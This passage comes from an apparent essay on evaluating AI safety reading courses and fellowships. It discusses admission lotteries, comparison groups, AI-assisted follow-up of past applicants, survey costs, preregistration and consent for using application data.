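People who expect advanced AI within a few years object that the field can't wait for a study. Someone from MATS said that every round matters, that the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that choosing slightly weaker fellows would waste scarce mentors' time. These are reasonable arguments against randomizing admission to a research fellowship in which mentors choose whom they work with. They are weak arguments against following up past applicants, because doing so doesn't affect current applicants and the people who applied in 2022 have already had more than four years to change careers.

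The objection is also weaker for a lottery for places on a reading course. Staff would still admit everyone they were confident about, and facilitators don't choose their participants. The course would lose something if staff can see differences between borderline applicants, but the March 2024 ratings suggest it wouldn't lose much.

A more serious worry is that a lottery would be unfair. One supporter of comparison groups called it potentially "a bit savage" at a critical point in someone's career. But a course with too few places has to turn someone away, and in March 2024 the number of facilitators limited the number of places. When staff can barely tell two applicants apart, drawing lots is at least as fair as following a hunch. Organizers should explain the rules on the application form and let applicants who lose the draw apply again later. The study would keep those applicants in the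 comparison group even if they later got in.

A lottery is harder to defend when there are places for everyone who is good enough. An ML4Good staff member said that some programmes accept whoever passes a fixed standard and grow or shrink to fit. To run a lottery, such a course would have to turn away people it wanted or admit some it would normally reject. Admitting a few extra people seems better, as long as they do the reading and don't spoil the discussion.

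A study at the cutoff would also reveal little about the few participants who may account for most of a programme's impact, because organizers would never leave the admission of standout applicants to chance. But some future high performers don't stand out when they apply. In March 2024, 20% of the participants Jones classed as strong had been rated "neutral". The share would be higher if he had gone by performance on the course alone, because he automatically counted everyone rated "strong yes" as strong. A separate review of 60 junior AI safety researchers found that one of the two who did best had at first seemed below average.

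A lottery will therefore include some of these people, but probably too few to measure their effect. If one participant in 500 founds an important organization, a group of 1,000 will contain about two. Interviews with the founders and their early colleagues would be more useful in such cases.

Rejected applicants may also study the free readings or join another course. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* distinguishes near misses from people who need more training, and recommends directing the latter to an easier programme. This is kind to applicants but makes the accepted and rejected groups more alike. If other courses gave the comparison group a quarter of the benefit, a 6-point difference would shrink to 4.5, and the study would need about 1,730 people per group instead of 960.

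A funder may want the smaller figure, because it measures what an extra place adds when people have alternatives. It does not show that reading courses in general do little. Researchers should ask both groups what they read and which programmes they joined, so that they can tell whether the course had little effect or the comparison group studied similar material elsewhere.

### Finding people afterwards

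Public career records have made these studies much less work, and AI can now do most of the searching. Two people spending 15 minutes each per applicant would need 1,000 hours in total for 2,000 applicants. If AI found the records and they spent five minutes each per applicant checking them, they would need about 330. AI will sometimes confuse two people with the same name, so its results need checking. Researchers must also search for both groups in the same way.

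Hiding who took the course from the people judging the records would first require removing any mention of the certificate that BlueDot Impact's participants can share on LinkedIn. Alumni may also have learned to describe ordinary work in the language of AI safety. A written rule about which employers and duties count as AI safety work would reduce that problem.

A survey could supply the missing data, especially on people with no public profile. Paying 2,000 people $50 each would cost $100,000, less than half a percent of BlueDot Impact's 2025 grant from its main funder. People who didn't get a place should be paid the same as those who did, since they have less reason to help.

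An organizer with the data could also run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result were good. To prevent this, researchers should register the outcome, the method and a publication date before anyone looks up the applicants.

The organizer also needs a proper basis for using the applications, because people submitted them to get a place on a course. The auditor recommended asking past applicants for consent, or documenting why the study is a legitimate use of their data, and keeping names out of the analysis. If the organizer relies on consent, it should report how many people in each group consented, because those who refuse may differ from those who agree. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough, as long as ticking it doesn't affect who gets in.
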